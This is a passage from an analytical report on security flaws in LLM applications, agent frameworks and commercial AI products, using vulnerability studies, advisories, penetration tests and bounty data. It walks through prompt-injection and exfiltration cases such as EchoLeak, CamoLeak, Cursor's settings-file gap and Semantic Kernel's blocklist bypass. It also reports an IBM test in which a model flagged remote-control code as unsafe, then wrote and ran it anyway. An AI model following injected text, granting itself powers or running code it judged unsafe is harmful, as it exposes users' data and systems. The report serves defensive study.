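Three other studies cover a wider range of software. Of these, *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined the most confirmed flaws, with 529 from January 2023 to October 2024 in 75 projects. Applications accounted for 50.3% of the flaws, software for training, running and monitoring models for 42.7%, and data storage for the rest.

Path traversal was the most common mistake by a wide margin, with 130 flaws. But four projects (AnythingLLM, Lunary, MLflow and Paddle) accounted for a third of the dataset, so the habits of a few teams may have shaped the totals. Most of the reports came through huntr, a platform that pays bounties for flaws in AI software, so its reward rules may also have influenced them.

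In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu compared applications with inference frameworks, the programs that run a model on an organisation's own computers. They started with 89 popular applications and found published advisories for only ten, 21 in all. The lack of advisories for the other 79 is little evidence that they were secure. Three inference frameworks had 29 advisories in total, 18 of them for vLLM.

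The two kinds of software had quite different problems:

- In the applications, the commonest flaws were server-side request forgery (6) and cross-site scripting (5), followed by missing authentication or authorisation (3). These are typical of software that people use through a browser.
- In the inference frameworks, the commonest were denial of service (10) and flaws that let an attacker run code from a distance (7). Many arose from memory errors or unsafe deserialisation.

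Some of the inference frameworks' flaws come from trusting model files. Users often download models shared by strangers, and a malicious file can exploit errors in the code that loads it. Checks on prompts and outputs do not prevent this, because the damage can occur before the model generates any text. Loading files in a format that cannot contain code helps.

Gomez-Rangel and colleagues also found that 15 of the 29 framework advisories had no CWE label. They take this as a sign that existing categories fit LLM software badly, because some of the flaws involve features such as reusing earlier prompts to save computing time. The missing labels are weak evidence for a new class of flaw, because maintainers may simply have skipped the field. The consequences the paper describes, such as crashes and information leaking through response times, are also familiar.

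Ma and colleagues asked the narrowest question, whether the attack could work without the model. They collected 2,888 records for 230 open-source components on huntr's list. Five researchers reconstructed how each attack proceeded and judged that only 116 of the records were related to LLMs, and that in 41 the model's own action was a necessary step.

The four studies give very different figures for how often the model is involved, largely because they define involvement differently.

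| Study | What counts | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | The attack passes through the prompts, model or retrieval system | 82 of 221 | 37% |
| Gomez-Rangel and colleagues | The harm falls on the model or its data | 3 of 50 | 6% |
| Wang and colleagues | The flaw is labelled as a failure to validate model output | 28 of 529 | 5% |
| Ma and colleagues | The attack cannot work without the model's action | 41 of 2,888 | 1.4% |

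The share depends as much on the choice of software as on the definition. Most of Ma and colleagues' records are unrelated to LLMs, and among the 116 that are related, the share is 35%. Shen and colleagues' share falls to 29% if one counts only flaws that depend on the model's output. So in software built around LLMs, the model may be a necessary part of the attack in roughly a third of published flaws. The two datasets probably overlap, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues' three cases had ordinary causes, with missing access checks exposing a credential for a model server, private chats, and a file of access keys.

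Flaws that depend on the model are a minority, but they tend to be serious. Ma and colleagues found that 51% of the 41 such flaws they studied were critical, a larger share than in any of their comparison datasets, though their paper gives two different figures for the size of the gap. In 20 of the 41, the software ran code or evaluated an expression that the model had written. In seven it ran a database query written by the model, and in another seven the model chose a privileged action or filled in its details. In the other seven, the software displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely. In ChuanhuChatGPT, for example, the developers had turned off sanitisation in the chat window, so a browser would run any script that appeared in a reply.

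### Are access control failures growing?

Access control, meaning authentication and authorisation, accounts for 65 flaws (12.3%) in Wang and colleagues' data, which end in October 2024, although the individual weaknesses they list under it add up to 76. Some of these are simple oversights. In Lunary, a platform for monitoring LLM applications, users removed from an organisation could still read and change its prompts because the software kept accepting their old login tokens. Many users put the software they install on an open network, but Wang and colleagues think many developers assume it will run on a private machine.

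Costa's more recent analysis for the security vendor Safety, *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, covers the 1,352 advisories that GitHub reviewed for Python packages between January and June 2026. The share involving AI tools rose from 16% in January to 34% in June. Missing authorisation made up 12% of the AI advisories, access to other users' records 9%, and missing authentication 8%. Together these account for 29%, more than twice the share Wang and colleagues found.

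This evidence is not enough to conclude that developers have become twice as careless. Costa gives one access control figure for the whole half-year, so her data cannot show a trend within it. Wang and colleagues included training software, which often has no user accounts to protect. A single agent framework, PraisonAI, also accounted for 120 of Costa's 347 AI advisories. When she excluded it, the number of advisories still nearly tripled, from 16 in January to 47 in June. PraisonAI alone therefore doesn't explain the rise, but we can't tell from this recalculation how common access control failures are in the other projects.

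People have also been finding far more flaws of every kind. GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, about five times its usual monthly number, according to Aviatrix's summary of GitHub's figures. Private reports to maintainers rose from about 550 a week in January to over 3,000 a week by May. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* adds that some advisories have taken several weeks to process since mid-April, so the publication month is no longer a good guide to when somebody found the flaw.

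*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities in all software more than doubled in 2026. AI is probably responsible for much of the increase. Reports of severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code also became several times more frequent, which suggests that the increase comes more from better searching than from worse programming.

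Better searching could raise the share of access control flaws in advisories even if developers make no more of them than before, because older scanners are bad at finding them. In a test reported in *ABSENTIA* (2026), two standard scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of 30 published access control flaws in 25 open-source applications. Such scanners look for dangerous data moving through a program, and a missing permission check doesn't create that pattern. The paper's new tool found 19 of the 30, although only about half of its alarms were correct.

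The number of published access control flaws in AI tools is therefore almost certainly growing, and their share of advisories has probably risen too. Whether developers make these mistakes more often is unknown.

### Many minor advisories and many severe ones

PraisonAI, a multi-agent framework with about 8,400 GitHub stars, had 120 advisories in the first half of 2026, 83% of them high or critical. They came in bursts, including 38 on 18 June, and many follow the same detailed format. Costa infers that somebody audited the code systematically, possibly with AI, though the records are not enough to confirm that. All 120 advisories list a fixed version.

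Several PraisonAI flaws are failures of access control in its plainest form:

- One server lets other programs control agents over a network. If the operator had never set an access token, the function that should have checked the token approved every request, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-466*. Anyone who could reach the server could then list, run or remove agents.
- The platform for shared workspaces checked that a user belonged to a workspace. It did not check that the agent the user asked to change belonged to the same one, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Praisonai-Platform package*.
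- Another interface ran agents on request with no authentication at all. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3511* (2026), published in July, gives it a severity of 9.8.

Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for PraisonAI in pypi* lists a sandbox with a fault like that of the token check. The sandbox ran code without restrictions if a Linux security feature it relied on was unavailable. Both safeguards stopped working when something they needed was missing, and it would be safer to refuse the request in that situation. None of these attacks requires prompt injection, but a stranger who gets in can command an agent and use whatever tools and credentials the operator has given it.

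OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps, has a much longer list of advisories. It passed 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April by where each flaw occurred.

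| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Gateway that authenticates and connects the other parts | 121 |
| Connections to messaging apps | 119 |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 |
| Passing of the model's requests to tools | 69 |
| Sandbox | 39 |
| Plug-ins and skills | 28 |
| Text that the model reads | 11 |
| Other | 6 |

Just over half of the advisories concern the gateway and the messaging connections. OpenClaw supports 15 messaging platforms, and the developers wrote a separate sender-identity check for each. Many of these checks relied on details that senders can change, such as a display name. Only 2% of the advisories concern the text that the model reads, although attackers may need to manipulate the model to exploit some of the other flaws. The framework also let the operator's settings determine how strong the sandbox was. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026),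 an audit of similar agents, treats such weak confinement as one of five main categories of flaw because it lets a harmless-looking operation reach further into the computer than it should.

OpenClaw's advisories are milder on average than PraisonAI's. Costa, in *npm's AI Severity Number Doesn't Mean What It Looks Like*, counted 710 AI advisories for JavaScript packages in the first half of 2026, 550 of them for OpenClaw. Of the 710, 44.5% were rated high or critical, but the share rose to 65.0% when she excluded OpenClaw. These figures imply that about 39% of OpenClaw's advisories were high or critical. Non-AI packages can also have long lists of minor flaws. The Python PDF library pypdf had 26 advisories in the same period, none of them high or critical. Costa attributes such records to close scrutiny of mature, widely used code.

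OpenClaw fits that description less well. Its 39% amounts to about 210 severe advisories, roughly twice as many as PraisonAI had. Judging by GitHub stars, it also has far more users.

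## What went wrong in shipped products that read untrusted text?

Public records and researchers' reports on seven flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to show how a stranger's text came to control a shipped product. Counts of flaws show only which mistakes recur. Two of the seven flaws were in chat assistants, one in a coding tool, and four in agent frameworks or similar platforms. The vendors have changed the software in every case.

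| Flaw | Untrusted content | What the product could do | Safeguard that was absent or failed | Vendor's change | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | An email from outside the organisation | Read the user's emails and files | Input filter, link removal and limits on outbound connections all failed | Fix on Microsoft's servers, May 2025 | None |
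| GitHub Copilot Chat: CamoLeak (2025) | Text planted by another person | Read whatever the user could, including private code | Limits on outbound connections failed | No more images in the chat, August 2025 | Demonstration only |
| Cursor (CVE-2025-54135) | Outside content that the agent read while working | Write files in the user's project, including tool settings | No human approval for creating a sensitive file | Fix in version 1.3.9 | None |
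| Semantic Kernel, search (CVE-2026-26030) | Any text that could influence the agent | Run Python code on the host computer | Blocklist on model output failed | Mainly an allowlist, in version 1.39.4 | None |
| Semantic Kernel, file transfer (CVE-2026-25592) | Any text that could influence the agent | Save files anywhere on the host computer | No least privilege: the model could call a function meant for developers | Function hidden from the model, in version 1.71.0 | None |
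| AutoGen Studio (2026) | A web page that an agent opened | Start programs under the developer's account | No authentication on a local service | Authentication, and commands no longer taken from the request | Demonstration only |
| Flowise (CVE-2026-70477) | Input to a workflow that analyses data files | Run Python code on the server | Blocklist failed, and there was no proper sandbox | Fix in version 3.1.3 | None reported |

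The evidence for the last column is the weakest. For EchoLeak, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none". CISA recorded that assessment on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public. For Cursor, MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) has a similar entry from August 2025. For Semantic Kernel, CraftedSignal's *AI Agent Frameworks Vulnerable to RCE via Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that neither flaw is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks.

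These entries mean only that nobody had confirmed an attack, so attacks may still have taken place. Any traces of an attack on Semantic Kernel would be on the computers of the organisations that run agents built with it, so Microsoft (2026), in its analysis of the two flaws, advises those organisations to search their records from the whole period before they upgraded.

### Assistants that leaked what they could read

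Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by drawing on their emails and files. In January 2025, Aim Security found that one email from outside could make Copilot send confidential material to the attacker. The attack worked without the victim clicking on anything, as long as they later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email while answering.

The CVE record is little help in understanding this. It describes the flaw in one sentence and lists no affected version, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Even the severity is unsettled, with Microsoft's score at 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database's at 7.5. The useful detail comes from Aim and from Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study of how three safeguards failed one after another:

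- A classifier that looks for injected instructions did not recognise the email as an attack.
- Code that removes external links from Copilot's answers did not cover every way of writing a link.
- A rule limited the sites from which an answer could load images, but a Microsoft service on the permitted list could relay data elsewhere.

All three safeguards inspected either the input or the output. A stranger's email and the company's confidential files could still end up in the same prompt, which Reddy and Gujral classify as a breach of least privilege.

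They also overstate EchoLeak's novelty by calling it the first known case of prompt injection being used to extract data from a production AI system. In a 2024 post about GitHub Copilot Chat, Willison had already listed ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM as products with the same basic weakness. If a chat window has access to private data and untrusted text, and displays images from the web, an attacker can send the data out in an image's address. EchoLeak was more notable for how little the victim had to do and how many safeguards failed.

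GitHub's Copilot Chat had this problem twice. In 2024 GitHub stopped the version in the VS Code editor from loading images from untrusted sites. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that in June 2025 a researcher found that the version on GitHub's website could leak private source code and passwords. Images there loaded only through GitHub's own relay, and the attack sent data out through that relay. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* reports that the assistant had all of the user's permissions, so it could open any private repository that the user could. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) notes that proof-of-concept attacks extracted data.

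This time GitHub disabled images in the chat completely. That stopped the silent leak, but the researcher could also control Copilot's answers and make it recommend malicious code. Removing images doesn't prevent that, so users still have to judge Copilot's suggestions for themselves.

### Coding assistants that could change their own settings

The developers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had adopted human approval, one of the recommended safeguards, but left a gap. According to MITRE, the agent needed the user's approval to edit certain sensitive files but not to create them. One of these files lists the agent's MCP servers, programs that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol standard. If a project didn't have this file yet, an agent under an attacker's influence could create it and so run code on the user's computer. According to Cursor's advisory, quoted by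 SecurityWeek, an attacker would first need a separate prompt injection, but that is not much of an obstacle when the tool regularly reads other people's code and documents.

In the same month, Microsoft disclosed a similar flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* traces it to Copilot's ability to change a project's settings file without the user's approval. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* gives it a severity score of 7.8, lower than the Cursor flaw's 8.6.

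Two competing products had nearly the same gap. The developers probably saw a settings file as just another project file, and a coding agent has to write files to be useful. But an agent that can write its own settings can give itself new powers, and the approval step then protects very little. The six agencies' rule that an agent must never decide which actions need approval covers this case.

### Frameworks that ran what the model produced

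Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source agent framework, with over 27,000 stars on GitHub. Microsoft illustrates the first of the framework's two flaws with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search function with the city's name. The framework inserted that name into a short Python expression, which it ran to filter the list of hotels. Anyone who could influence the model could therefore change the code that ran. The CVE record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), classifies the flaw as code injection and gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

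The framework's developers had foreseen the danger. Before running an expression, the software checked its structure, rejected forbidden names and removed access to Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's own researchers still got past these checks, because Python offers many routes to the same function and the list of forbidden names did not cover them all. The new version instead permits comparisons, arithmetic, simple logic and a few safe functions, and rejects nearly everything else. It keeps one blocklist as an extra layer.

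Flowise, a platform for assembling LLM workflows, includes an agent for data files that runs Python written by the model. Unlike the hotel search, which only has to compare pieces of text, this agent needs to run code. BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026) reports that a blocklist was the main barrier here too and that the code ran without a proper sandbox. An attacker could take control of an exposed server without logging in, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.8. An allowlist as narrow as Semantic Kernel's would probably make such an agent useless. A sandbox suits it better because it limits the damage whatever code the model writes.

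The second flaw in Semantic Kernel shows that even an intact sandbox may not protect the host computer. The framework can run model-written Python in an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud, and its helper functions copy files between that environment and the host. In the version for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, somebody had accidentally marked the download helper as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where on the host to save a file. The upload helper accepted any location on the host, so it could copy private keys into the sandbox.

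Microsoft removed the mark, so the model can no longer call the download helper. Developers can still call it from their own code, but a new check restricts which folders the helper can write to. Microsoft describes the matching protection for uploads as opt-in.

### Attacks that did not have to fool the model

AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft interface for designing and testing agents, included a local service that could start other programs. The service accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. This defence is sensible when a person opens a hostile website, because the browser reveals where the request came from, but it fails when an agent on the same computer does the browsing. Microsoft (2026) found that a page opened by such an agent could reach the service and start programs under the developer's account.

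The service also did not check who was connecting, even if the operator had turned on authentication for the rest of the application, and it had no allowlist of programs it could run. Microsoft's fix adds the missing check and stops the service from taking its command from the incoming request. Microsoft advises other developers to keep an allowlist as well, but doesn't mention one among its own changes.

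Once the web page was open, its code made the connection without the model having to follow any instruction, so better training would not have prevented it at that stage. Microsoft acknowledges that its injection filter could catch only an earlier stage, in which planted text steers the agent towards the page.

Accounts also differ on who was exposed. Microsoft said the affected code never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public index from which most developers install Python software, but The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-release versions from PyPI and found the flaw in both. Neither had been withdrawn, and PyPI had no corrected version. An ordinary installation skips pre-releases, so few people were probably affected, but anyone who had chosen one of those versions would have concluded from Microsoft's notice that they were safe.

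In a similar case from July 2026, Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, ran built-in tasks in response to a click without checking that the user had made it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another browser extension could imitate the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated its severity high, or critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking. The victim must already have installed a hostile extension, so this attack is harder to arrange than sending an email. By September the problem no longer looked specific to one company. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon as well as Claude's.

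Two other reports from July concern agents that an attacker could reach without an extension. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, describes a flaw through which a single phishing link could have created malicious agents. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reports a test in which researchers could trick four of seven popular AI browsers into handing over personal data. This report is unusual in giving the number of products tested. More than half failed, so the individual cases are unlikely to be rare exceptions, although seven popular products are not a random sample.

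### The shared structure, and what the fixes removed

All seven flaws in the table combine three elements: untrusted input, access to something valuable, and a way to act or send data out. Willison calls the version that leaks private data the "lethal trifecta". In the coding tool and the frameworks, the third element is the ability to run code rather than an outbound channel, so an attacker can do harm even if the agent has read nothing confidential.

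In nearly every case, the developers had put a barrier between these elements, such as a filter, an approval step or a rule about local connections. Each barrier covered the situations its designers had expected. For example, the link remover handled ordinary links, and the approval step handled edits to existing files.

Some of the fixes take an element away, at least for one route:

- GitHub removed a way out when it turned off images.
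- Microsoft removed a way to act when it hid the download helper from the model.
- After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts, which removes the untrusted input.

Fixes of this kind work however the attacker words the message, but they make the product less useful. GitHub's users lost images in the chat, and a Copilot that ignores outside email may miss a message the user needs. Closing one route for leaking data may also leave others open.

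Other fixes filter out known forms of attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also began to strip certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. This should stop EchoLeak and close copies, but not attacks in forms the filter doesn't recognise. The allowlist in Semantic Kernel's search depends less on knowing the attack in advance. It still inspects what the model wrote, but it rejects expressions that nobody anticipated, whereas the old blocklist would have run them.

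Outsiders can't easily tell whether EchoLeak's fix covered the wider problem. Microsoft's June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), has the same title as EchoLeak's and concerns another command injection that could leak data from Copilot. Microsoft had published one more advisory under that title in May. The public descriptions are too brief to show whether these are variants of EchoLeak or unrelated bugs in a large product.

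### The vendors' case for filters and training

Microsoft argues for layered defences because it assumes some injections will succeed. In July 2025, it distinguished probabilistic measures, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail (Microsoft, 2025). The probabilistic measures include a classifier called Prompt Shields and a way of marking outside text called Spotlighting. One version of Spotlighting puts a special character between all the words of an untrusted document. The deterministic measures include access controls and blocking known routes for leaking data. Where neither kind is enough, Microsoft asks the user to confirm, so Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the user has to send it.

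Probabilistic layers delay attackers and may expose them. In a hypothetical system where a filter stops 90% of injections and a trained model ignores 90% of the rest, one in a hundred gets through. An attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. But the filter would also stop about 90 of those attempts, and Microsoft sends such detections to the customer's security team as alerts.

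The calculation overstates the protection the layers provide because it treats them as independent. An attacker who can study the product will write a single message to get past all of them, as Aim's researchers did with EchoLeak.

The evidence that training helps comes mainly from the vendors. OpenAI credits training with defeating most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT. Microsoft reports that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours that people had reported in Copilot. That is progress against those attacks, but we can't tell from it which layer was responsible or how Copilot would handle a reworded version.

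Deterministic measures protect only against the cases their rules cover. The link remover and image rule in the EchoLeak case and Semantic Kernel's blocklist were all ordinary code that ran as written. Microsoft's guarantee applies to "a particular attack", so a rule that covers only some ways of writing a link does not guarantee protection against the others. OWASP's advice to plan for a compromised model is therefore a better guide to choosing safeguards than whether they are deterministic.

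An email assistant, like the shop's agent, needs all three elements to do its job. Its developer can restrict what it sends and changes, but filters and training are the main protection against attacks that those restrictions don't stop, such as a summary that misleads its reader.

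## What do penetration tests and bug bounties find in commercial products?

Companies offer bug bounties and also arrange penetration tests, in which a hired or in-house team attacks an agreed target for a limited time, often with access to the code. Large commercial developers usually also have coding standards, security reviews and a release process, so one might expect their products to contain fewer mistakes than open-source projects, or at least subtler ones. A few published penetration tests offer some evidence on this.

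### IBM's tests of two agent products

Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested two proprietary agent products in 2025, neither of which they name. One was an assistant for GitHub, the site where developers store code and discuss bugs. When a developer added a special tag to a bug report, the assistant read the report and a copy of the project's code. One group of agents found the fault and suggested a fix. If the developer had turned on editing, other agents wrote new code, and another model picked the best version for the developer to review.

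The testers had the assistant's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy they could attack without putting real customers at risk. They think an outsider could have worked out much the same, because anyone could try the assistant on their own project and it gave detailed feedback even when an attack failed.

A user with permission only to read a project and report bugs could do serious damage. When a bug report contradicted the code, the assistant often followed the report, so a false description of an error could lead it to recommend a harmful change. An attacker could also make the assistant run commands on its host server. Through that server, the testers reached cloud storage that held copies of other projects.

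The other product was a platform on which users assemble chatbot agents from ready-made tools and publish them. The testers wanted to know whether an ordinary user could get into the underlying servers, not whether one could build a harmful chatbot, which is trivially easy. Two features let users in. One was a Python interpreter that ran code written by the model. When the testers asked for code that would let them control the server remotely, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The other feature ran code that users wrote for their own tools. It did not involve the model, so safety training could not have helped.

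The testers gave their findings to the people responsible for both products. The paper does not report whether anyone fixed the flaws.

### Why the developers' safeguards fell short

After the tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what protection they had relied on.

The GitHub assistant's developers relied partly on human approval, arguing that a user who tags a bug report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the user could miss text that the assistant read, because GitHub shows people a formatted page and an attacker can hide instructions that appear only in the raw text. The user also gave approval before the assistant had chosen any actions, so the approval could not be informed. By the time the user could review the proposed code, the assistant had already run its commands on the server.

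The same developers had also restricted which commands the assistant could run. They permitted the commands it often used in benchmark tests, except those they considered dangerous, and banned certain options. The filter compared a command's text with fixed patterns and did not analyze what the command would do. Some permitted commands have little-known features that can start other programs, and a match with the permitted list could also switch off the check for forbidden commands.

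Microsoft's fix for Semantic Kernel uses an allowlist that permits little more than simple expressions, whereas the GitHub assistant's allowlist permitted whole programs. To use a list of programs safely, the developers would have had to know everything each program can do.

The third protection was existing cloud security. The infrastructure had previously hosted ordinary applications, and the developers assumed it was secure enough for agents. Unlike an ordinary application, which offers a fixed set of functions, an agent can write and run new code in response to a stranger's text. The monitoring systems did not flag the attacks because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The logs also did not always record the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which investigators would need to reconstruct what happened.

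A good sandbox would have limited the damage from these weaknesses. The agent platform ran its code in a container, which separates programs that share a server, but the container's settings did not limit outbound connections and did little to restrict requests to the operating system. The container also held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Data persisted between sessions, so one user might have been able to read what another had left behind. The GitHub assistant's container had similar gaps.

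### A shared environment in Google's Dialogflow CX

Google's Dialogflow CX had much the same problem. Companies use it to build chatbots for customer support, financial services and health care, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Developers can add their own Python code to a chatbot, and Google runs that code on servers the customer can't inspect.

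Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) reports that all chatbots with such code in one customer's project shared a single environment, and that the code could change the environment's files. Someone with permission to edit one chatbot could therefore take over the others, read their conversations and make them ask people for passwords.

The table compares what the three products' environments allowed.

| | GitHub assistant | Agent platform | Dialogflow CX |
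|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to outside servers | Allowed | Unrestricted | Unrestricted, even if the customer had set up a barrier against data leaks |
| Sensitive material within reach | Copies of other projects | Certificates and details of internal services | Conversations, and access tokens for a low-privileged Google account |
| Weak separation | Between projects | Between sessions | Between chatbots in one customer's project |
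| Did the attack have to go through the model? | Yes | No | No |

The Dialogflow flaw was harder to exploit than EchoLeak, which required only an email. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker needed an edit permission, so the realistic threats were a malicious insider or a hijacked developer account. But a company that let a contractor edit one minor chatbot would not have known that it was also giving the contractor access to its other chatbots.

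Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the work in June. Varonis knows of no attacks before the fix, but this is weak evidence that none happened, because Google's logs did not record changes to the shared environment. Varonis sells security software, and its article recommends that customers buy the kind of monitoring it offers.

Two other Dialogflow CX flaws let people with limited rights gain much wider ones. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-12952* describes how a developer with rights over one agent could gain rights over a whole project, until Google fixed the problem in February 2025. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764* describes a missing permission check, rated 9.4 for severity, which Google patched in March 2026. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a related weakness in Vertex AI, another Google platform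 for building agents. Vertex AI's default permissions let an agent read everything in the customer's cloud storage for that project. Google had trouble keeping agents' permissions narrow even though it can afford formal review.

### What other testers find most often

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, has a team that attacks LLM applications before they go into production. In October 2025 NVIDIA published the team's three most significant findings:

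- Applications run code written by the model without enough isolation. Developers may introduce this feature to draw charts, then extend it to calculations or database queries.
- Document search doesn't respect permissions. Some applications collect documents through an account that can read too much, and then show them to employees who shouldn't see them. Others let too many people add material. If the search covers a user's email, anyone who writes to that user can plant instructions.
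- Chat windows display images and links that the model has written, which opens the same route for leaks as in GitHub Copilot Chat. The researcher Johann Rehberger described this problem in mid-2023, and NVIDIA's team was still finding it.

NVIDIA says the team has assessed "dozens" of applications but doesn't say how many had each flaw. The company has a commercial interest in persuading developers that they can build LLM applications safely, and it calls its recommendations straightforward. The main themes are not new. TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024) reports that NVIDIA's Richard Harang named insecure plug-ins and indirect prompt injection as two of that year's biggest problems.

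Faulty document permissions rarely appear in open-source advisories. Shifat and colleagues classified only one of their 100 advisories under the OWASP category for retrieval weaknesses. The most likely reason is that the mistake is in how one company connected its own documents to the LLM, so there is no faulty package to publish an advisory about.

NCC Group, a security consultancy, says its testers regularly find serious flaws in applications whose developers mistook guardrails, such as instructions and filters meant to control the model's behavior, for secure design.

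*The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), by Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, gives the most detailed breakdown of findings. The table shows its main categories. The severity column appears to give the share that testers rated high risk.

| Finding | Share of AI findings | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Insecure output handling | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6.2% | 28.0% |
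| Excessive agency | 4.0% | 37.5% |

Prompt injection is far more prominent in these findings than in the public incident counts that OWASP checked, which supports the suspicion that many injections never reach a public database. Clients pay for a list of every flaw found, whether or not it merits a CVE. But testers also look for prompt injection specifically, and they will usually find some because no model resists it completely. Kroll, another firm that sells such tests, reports prompt injection in 92% of its AI assessments and rates 80% of those flaws as medium or high risk. It publishes these figures on a page that advertises the service, without giving a sample size or period.

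### Are bounty reports about AI really surging?

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for other companies. It also sells AI security testing, so it benefits if customers think AI flaws are multiplying. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) covers about 84,900 valid reports on all kinds of software from July 2024 to June 2025. Valid AI reports rose by 210% in a year, and total rewards for them rose by 339%. Valid reports about prompt injection rose by 540%.

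Some of these reports concern problems other than security. HackerOne attributes 35% of the increase to what it calls AI safety, which includes unethical uses and unreliable output.

The newest figures, from HackerOne (2026), cover 92,194 valid reports from July 2025 to June 2026. In these figures, valid AI reports grew by 222% over two years. HackerOne's CEO, Kara Sprague, said in an interview that the number of programmes covering AI had doubled over the same period (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). Some of the growth therefore comes from companies inviting more reports. The last row of the table divides the growth in reports by the growth in programmes.

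| | 2025 figures, one year | 2026 figures, two years |
|---|---|---|
| Valid AI reports | up 210% | up 222% |
| Programmes covering AI | up 270% | up 100% |
| Valid AI reports per programme | down 16% | up 61% |

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, probably because HackerOne changed its definitions. The 2025 report, for example, counts any programme that received a valid AI report, even if AI was not officially in scope. If HackerOne had counted the same way both times, AI reports would have grown by only about 4% in the most recent year, and the number of programmes covering AI would have fallen by almost half. A fall that large is very unlikely when companies are adding AI to so many products.

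HackerOne also changed its categories. The 2025 report used an older OWASP list that had no separate category for leaked system prompts. The 2026 figures include one, and it grew fastest, by 557% in two years, but this may only reflect researchers starting to use a label that few had used before. The 264% rise in reports of improper output handling is more informative because the older list had an equivalent category. Shen and colleagues found the same problem, unchecked model output, in open-source agents.

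Researchers are reporting more AI flaws to companies than they did two years ago, but it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the average product has become less secure.

### How many serious findings get fixed

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) is an independent analysis of Cobalt's records from more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of the findings in AI and LLM products as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers had fixed only 38% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of test but up from 21% a year earlier.

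Cyentia also reports that the typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings, but this is hard to compare with the 38%, which seems to combine the findings of all organisations. A few customers with many unfixed flaws could therefore pull the 38% down. Two other comparisons are fairer. Cobalt puts the share fixed for programming interfaces at 77.3%. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* reports that, in the previous year's data, customers had fixed 69% of all serious findings and 21% of those in LLM applications. The gap is large in both comparisons, although Cobalt and Cyentia's summaries do not give the number of AI tests behind it.

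In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollman attributes the low share of fixed findings to flaws in the models themselves, which customers often can't fix. That is plausible for prompt injection, the largest category. It is less convincing for insecure output handling and excessive agency, because the customer's own developers decide how to check the model's output and which tools it may use. If most AI tests are recent, the share may also be low because customers have had less time to fix what the tests found.

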